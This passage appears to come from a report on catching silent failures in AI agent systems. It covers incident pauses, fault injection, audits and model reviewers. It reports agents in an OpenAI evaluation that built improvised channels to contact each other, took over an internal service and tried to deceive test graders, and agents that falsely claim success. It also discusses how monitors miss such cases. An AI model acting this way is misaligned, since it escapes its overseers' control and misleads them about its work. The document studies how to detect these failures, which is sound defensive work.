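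Comparing the harm from an unnecessary pause with the harm from a missed break-in leaves out how people adapt. If most pauses prove unnecessary, researchers will resent them and responders will feel pressure to declare alerts false before the half hour is up. Responders could then dismiss alerts as automatically as people approve permission prompts. The main protection against this is more precise alerts. It also helps if the person who decides doesn't lose work when an experiment stops. A researcher whose experiment stops loses a day's work, while most of the harm from a missed break-in may fall on another company. The team running an experiment should therefore be able to supply evidence but not make the final decision.

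A narrow, reversible pause is easier to accept. Responders can pause one type of evaluation and leave the rest running, as OpenAI's planned shutdown tool should allow. They can also save the state of a run so that it can resume from the same point. In June, the decision concerned one evaluation run. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and was rebuilding part of its infrastructure.

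Default pauses suit testing better than live services. For example, no customer was waiting for ExploitGym to finish. An agent that schedules hospital transport or answers emergency messages can do serious harm by stopping, so its operators need a safe fallback, such as handing the work to people, before they adopt default pauses.

### Hindsight and an untested claim

Hindsight makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI does not state how many other alerts its staff investigated in May and June and rightly dismissed. If there were hundreds of similar ones, the June decision was an ordinary call that turned out badly, but if there were only a few, it was a serious lapse.

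A fairer test uses only what the responders had found by 27 June. They could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but they knew that agents in an evaluation with reduced safeguards had built their own means of communication and were using an internal service to move through the network. Those findings seem enough to justify a pause.

It is harder to say what a pause would have achieved. OpenAI says that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is narrower than the claim attributed to it in The Next Web's headline, that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. An earlier response might not have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July and repaired it, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

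That repair closed the routes the responders knew about. It did not change the models, which had learned during training to look for such routes and to use improvised channels to contact each other. Similarly, the recurrences in Wu's record followed repairs that addressed only the trigger. A pause gives people time to investigate, and its value depends on what they require before they restart. On 7 July, a stricter condition would have required an explanation of why the agents had taken over the service and some evidence that the agents would not try again.

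OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, had it been running at the time, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the models were very explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the test's graders, and OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its monitors read. But it gives no details of how it reached this conclusion, such as whether it replayed the recorded runs through the monitor or had adjusted the monitor after studying those same runs. It also does not say how many false pages the same settings would produce on ordinary work, which matters because a monitor that flags everything would also have flagged these agents.

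The claim is also about detection, which was not the main problem in June. People knew about the agents' behavior 14 days before the breach, and some had known for more than six weeks. A page one day before the breach would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents, so the default pause probably matters more than the new monitor.

### A rule for a small team

A company can settle these questions in advance without OpenAI's resources. Suppose the agent that produces the invoice digest also sends payment reminders to customers. Its operator and the manager could agree on the following rule.

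| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | The runtime cannot confirm the invoice data, and reminders are due to go out |
| Who can stop the reminders? | Whoever is on duty, without asking anyone |
| How long may they investigate first? | 30 minutes, and only if the runtime can hold the reminders meanwhile |
| What counts as a false alarm? | The agent's list of unpaid invoices matches the invoicing service |
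| What stops? | Only the reminders; the digest still goes out, with a note about the invoices |
| What if nobody responds? | The runtime keeps holding the reminders |
| Who else needs to know? | The manager, before she starts work, and any customer who has already received a wrong reminder |
| Who approves the restart? | A second person, after comparing ten reminders with the invoicing service |

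The rule can be strict because a reminder can go out a day late without much harm. Under the fourth row, reminders stay on hold until somebody has checked the list itself, even if an expired login would explain why it is empty. This prevents the mistake that OpenAI's responders may have made in June.

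## Testing whether warnings work

The rule for the payment reminders depends on the runtime detecting that it cannot confirm the invoice data and on an alert reaching whoever is on duty. Nobody has yet seen either happen. The team can test both by deliberately making a login expire on a quiet morning, rather than waiting for one to expire on its own.

### Breaking something on purpose

Engineers call the second approach fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Chaos engineering applies fault injection to running services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures deliberately.

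Wu uses the term "sabotage validation" for testing whether a check detects a fault, whereas chaos engineering mainly tests whether a system survives one. Whenever somebody adds a check, they introduce the violation it is meant to catch, confirm that the check fires, and undo the change.

Wu's team discovered the 67 checks that had been running empty code for months when it added a new rule, deliberately broke it, and found that the audit still reported a pass. The empty checks belonged to 21 of the system's rules. Reading the audit's results more carefully would not have revealed this, because an empty check and a working check on a healthy system both produce a pass.

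Sabotage exposed other faulty checks too. Some searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own text, so they could never fail. Some tests used sample data built on the same mistaken assumption as the code. In one incident, 12 tests passed even though the real system sent three messages instead of four. The tests missed the error because they used a heading format that the real program never produced.

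### Following the signal to a person

Wu's procedure ends when the check fires. A watchdog could pass it and still send every alarm to a placeholder phone number, as happened in Wu's system in April. To test the whole path, a team has to continue until a person responds. For the invoice digest, the test could go like this:

1. Choose the failure and write down what should happen. The invoicing service will refuse the login at 10:00, and the operator on duty, whom the plan names, should receive an alert by 10:15.
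2. Cause it safely. The team runs a copy of the digest job with a revoked login and sends the copy's digest to a test mailbox. The alert goes through the real route.
3. Follow the signal. Someone checks the tool's result, the log, the alert rule and the operator's phone, and notes where the signal stops.
4. Show the operator only the message, and ask what failed, what it affects and what to do next.
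5. Undo the change, run the job again, and confirm that it succeeds and the alert clears.

The team should also run the copy once with a working login, because a check that always fires would pass every sabotage test and only a fault-free run would expose it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark of 275 runs on five agent systems, pairs faulty and fault-free runs on the same input.

A team can take its test failures from its own incident reports. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses a wider set, matching the faults it studies to incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that uses the Model Context Protocol. These faults can be permanent, temporary or intermittent. The difference matters when testing alerts because retries should handle a fault that lasts a second, while an expired login should always produce an alert.

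Planted faults need a label so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* adds a header to each false response, and the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected step in the trace. But a label can reveal the fault that a diagnosis is supposed to find, so *When Agentic Executions Fail* removes its labels before diagnosis and stores them separately.

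The operator in the invoice test should likewise learn only after answering that it was a test. Responders still need a way to check whether a particular error was planted. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after tracing suspicious activity to an evaluation, and a team that tests often could dismiss a real alert in the same way.

The agent's own response is also worth recording. *AgentCheck* (2026) gives agents faulty tool results and sorts their responses into four groups: recovering, stopping and explaining why, treating the bad data as correct, and producing something useless. Whether the agent indicated that anything was wrong is a separate question. An agent that recovers without mentioning the fault has served the user well, but the runtime still needs to report the fault to the operator.

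Tests can be misleading if they don't check whether a warning reaches a person. In a blog post of 5 April 2026, Wu reported that the assistant had passed all 47 checks in seven simulated failures, including a stale scheduled job. The simulations used stand-ins for real components and took less than three seconds. Over the next three days, the outdated digest schedule and the missing paper notifications were discovered. As Wu describes them, the simulations tested how the software responded, but not whether a message arrived on anyone's phone.

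### An audit of 15 incidents

Partway through the study, Wu's team asked whether the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident, and if not, why not. They also asked whether the checks added afterward would block the same kind of failure. One incident can count in several rows of the results.

| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The existing checks could have fully prevented it | 0 of 15 |
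| The existing checks could have given partial early warning | 2 of 15 |
| The audit had no check of the relevant kind | 12 of 15 |
| The new checks are at least half effective against a repeat | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. This is reasonable, but the audit's score of zero is weak evidence for it. A failure that the audit caught in time would not be among the 15, so the selection of cases almost guaranteed that score, as it did the tests' score of nearly zero.

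The 12 misses are more informative because they show that a system can pass every check its team has written and still fail in a way that none of them covers. On 8 April, the system had 692 passing tests and met all 17 of its written rules, but nobody had asked whether its messages were going to the right phone number.

Wu, in *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself*, sorts checks into three depths. The table applies them to the invoice digest.

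| Depth | A check on the digest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The code includes a call to the invoicing service | The code never runs |
| Runtime | The login works from the account that runs the job | The job runs but produces a wrong count |
| Effect | The count matches the invoicing service, and the manager received the digest | The manager misunderstood the digest |

Five of the rules that Wu rated critical had checks at only one depth. The team now requires at least two for every critical rule. It also wrote a program to compare the list of scheduled jobs with the text of the checks, and found that 26 of the 31 jobs did not appear in any check. This comparison takes little effort, but it can miss gaps because a job may appear in a check that tests the wrong thing. It also requires an existing list, so it can't find failures that nobody has imagined. For those, Wu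 recommends regularly asking what could break without anyone noticing.

The 13 of 15 figure is a prediction by the people who wrote the new checks, and it includes partial coverage. People auditing their own work are more believable when they report faults than when they report successes, so the finding that 12 kinds of check were missing deserves more trust than the prediction of 13 repairs. Recreating each failure and counting how many set off an alarm would test the repairs better.

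### Sixteen planted faults

Wu's team tested its checks by planting 16 faults in the system's current code. Ten repeated known incidents, and six probed suspected blind spots. The first run caught fewer than 16, though Wu does not say how many. The team then added checks in response to the blind-spot faults, and the final run caught all 16.

The final score shows that the repairs worked on those 16 faults, but not how well the system would detect new ones, because the team already knew the 16 faults when it made the repairs. Even if all 16 had been new and randomly chosen, a system that detects only 83% of faults would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

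*Nidus* (2026) reports the score from its first test run, which is the useful one. Nidus is a system for AI-assisted engineering that checks every change to a project's requirements, components and the links between them. Its developers removed 49 elements from a test copy, one at a time, and the checks rejected only 32 of the removals (65%). The checks missed all five removals of connectors, and the developers then added a check for those. The checks also missed ten removals of rules, because the copy lacked a setting that protects these rules in production. A team that tests on a copy should therefore confirm that each miss and each success would also occur in the real system.

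A team can get a fairer score by asking someone who did not write the checks to choose the faults and keep some of them secret until the checks are finished. The secret faults can be used only once, because the team knows them after the first run.

### From a repair to a rule to a scanner

One of Wu's programs read a model's answers by line number, with the title on the first line and other fields on the lines after it. Occasionally the model left out a line, so every later field moved up one place and users received messages with a separator in place of the title. The team can respond to this kind of fault in three steps.

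| Step | What the team does about the garbled titles |
|---|---|
| Repair | Correct the program that sent them |
| Written rule | Require every program to find fields by their labels, never by line number |
| Scanner | Search all the code automatically for programs that count lines |

Repairing one program does not protect the others. The missing import that disabled validation in eight scripts was a mistake Wu's team had fixed elsewhere two days earlier. A written rule protects other programs only if developers remember it, while a scanner works even if they forget. By the end of the study, the team had 23 written rules and 14 scanners that ran in the daily audit and in the automated tests of new code.

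Wu reports no recurrence of any mistake whose rule had reached the scanner step, and says that a recurrence there is "structurally impossible". That claim is too strong, because the incidents cover eight weeks and the team added scanners along the way, so some had little time to fail. Suppose each of 14 mistakes would normally recur once a year, and each scanner had been running for a month. Even if the scanners did nothing, we would expect only about one recurrence in total, and there would be a 31% chance of seeing none.

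Wu also reports that every recurrence involved a problem that had been fixed but never written down as a rule. Written rules therefore had no recurrences even when they lacked a scanner, as some probably did, since there were 14 scanners for 23 rules. This supports writing rules down, but we can't tell from it how much the scanners added. The case for scanners is mostly common sense, because people forget rules and a daily search does not depend on memory.

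A scanner also finds only the pattern its author described. Silent failures kept appearing in Wu's system at a roughly constant rate, each in a form the team had not seen before.

### People who read the output

An automated test needs an oracle, a way to tell a right result from a wrong one. Many of the silent errors in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* had no well-defined oracle, which helps explain why tests missed them. A person reading the output can notice that something is odd without having defined the right result beforehand.

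In Wu's system, an operator spends half an hour each week reading the output and checking how many alerts were needless, how late messages were, how much useful information they contained and how good the replies were. This reading matters because people had found about 70% of the silent failures through the output. The remarks that led to discoveries were often vague, such as "this digest looks shallow". The operator may not write code during the session, presumably to avoid spending all of it on the first fault.

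With half an hour a week and about 40 scheduled jobs, an operator has roughly 45 seconds per job, which is enough to notice a missing or garbled message but not to verify a number. If carefully comparing a message with the original data takes five minutes, the operator can check six jobs a week and needs nearly seven weeks to check them all.

The team should therefore check the most important figures against their sources every week and rotate through the rest. If the manager opened the invoicing service every Monday and compared its count with the digest's, a false zero could last a week at most, compared with more than ten days in the sample incident report.

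### Models that review the output

Wu's team also built a reviewer, a model that checks the previous day's output against a list of quality criteria. It found several real problems, including a fabrication. It also revealed two bugs in itself. One was a wrong file path, the same kind of mistake as the missing registry file. The other was in how it sampled text, and caused it to report a truncation that had not happened. Presumably the reviewer received only an excerpt and treated its end as the end of the message. Wu doesn't report how many problems the reviewer missed or how many of its other findings were false.

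Wu is encouraged by earlier research in which strong models agreed with people's preferences between responses more than 80% of the time. But that research measured only preference, and a reader may well prefer a fluent answer that is false. Recent attempts to measure failure detection directly have had mixed results.

Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had falsely claimed success, using five ways of prompting them. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, even when the judge had the full task description, and the judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld. On the customer-service tasks, they tended to rely on how confident the agent's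 closing message sounded.

Simple classifiers that count words did much better, with 0.83 and 0.95. The first figure may be inflated, because a word counter could learn the same phrases that Advani used to label the customer-service runs. The AppWorld result does not have this problem, so it is more convincing. These classifiers need labeled examples from the system they will monitor, though, and a small team may have only a handful.

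A judge can also appear to detect failures when it is only suspicious of everything. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in successful runs and showed a model only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was the same with or without the fault, so the judge had nothing to go on. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those faulty runs. The solution is to subtract the share of clean runs that the judge flags:

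discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching clean runs flagged

| Planted fault | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the task's outcome | 84% | about 45% | 39 points |
| Left the outcome intact | 45% | about 40% | 5 points |

The same judge model did much better when Mohammadi told it to check each step of the run. It caught every fault of the four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. However, the faults were artificial, and models in Deng and colleagues' tests were much better at locating planted errors than natural ones.

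Two other results support the same conclusion. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a judge that read full transcripts gave the highest possible failure score to 640 of 660 runs, and its AUROC was 0.483, slightly worse than guessing. The paper limits this finding to one model with one prompt. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge that could not see the tool calls had a precision of only about 10% on answers from one small model, which stated its mistakes too confidently for the judge to detect them.

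A reviewer should therefore receive the tool results and instructions to check each step against them. The team should also test it on healthy runs before trusting its warnings. It could still miss the false zero in the invoice digest, because an empty list from the tool supports a count of zero. To catch that error, it would need its own access to the invoicing service, which would make it slower and more expensive and add another login that can expire. For now, reviewers seem most useful for choosing which outputs a person reads. The person should also read a few random outputs to see what the reviewer misses.

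### When the check causes the failure

Each check, scanner and reviewer is more software, and it can break or damage what it protects. The clearest example is the retry helper in Wu's system, whose repair made twenty scripts quit halfway through without an alert. Simplified, one of those scripts might look like this:

```
stop this script at the first error
run_with_retry(command)       # now returns an error if every attempt fails
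save the remaining results    # skipped
report how the job went       # skipped
```

A test of the helper alone would have passed, because the helper was correct to return the error. Deliberately making one command fail during a complete job would have exposed the problem, because the tester would have received neither a finished job nor an alert.

Wu describes another case in which a command erased every scheduled job. The team added three layers of protection and then had to debug them. In another series of incidents, the team made five fixes in a row when it only needed to copy one file. Wu argues that such failures come less from complicated parts than from combinations of simple ones. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 20 parts form 190 pairs and adding one guard creates 20 more.

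These cases are the reason for Wu's rule of trying to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one. The audit's growth from 36 checks on 9 April to 827 by 11 June shows how hard the rule is to follow, although the team adopted it only about five weeks before the second date. Wu says the team has since removed more duplicate representations than it has added governance rules, but does not claim that the system became simpler overall.

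The objection applies more strongly to permanent checks than to sabotage tests, which leave nothing behind if the team undoes them properly. Sabotage tests can also help the team decide which checks to retire. A check that never fires when someone plants the fault it is meant to catch provides no protection, and the team should repair or delete it. Two checks that always fire together may be duplicates, though the team may have reason to keep both if they use separate alarm routes.

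### Three measures to keep

A team can track whether its warnings are improving with three measures. The examples are invented figures for one quarter.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence span | Time from the start of each failure until a person learns of it | Median 6 hours, longest 10 days |
| Share found by users | Failures that a user noticed first ÷ all known failures | 5 of 20 (25%) |
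| Share of test faults that reached a person | Planted faults that the named person could explain and act on ÷ all planted faults | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Wu recommends reporting percentiles of the silence span, which works for a system with many failures. With only 20 failures, the median and the longest span are enough. A new detector can initially increase the longest recorded span by uncovering a failure that began months ago, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that the warnings have become worse.

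The share of errors found by users falls when alerts get better, but it also falls when users stop reading the output or stop complaining. The team should record planned readings separately from complaints and note how many readings took place. A drop in a quarter when nobody did the weekly reading is little evidence that alerts improved.

Of the three measures, the share of test faults is the only one where the team knows the total number of failures, because it caused them. The team should use new faults each quarter and count only the first attempt at each, or the score will drift toward a perfect one like Wu's. It also helps to record where each signal stopped. In the example, the system recorded 10 of the 12 faults, 7 alerts reached the operator's phone, and the operator could explain 5 of them. The biggest loss was between the log and the phone, so this team should work on its alert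 rules and delivery before it writes new checks.
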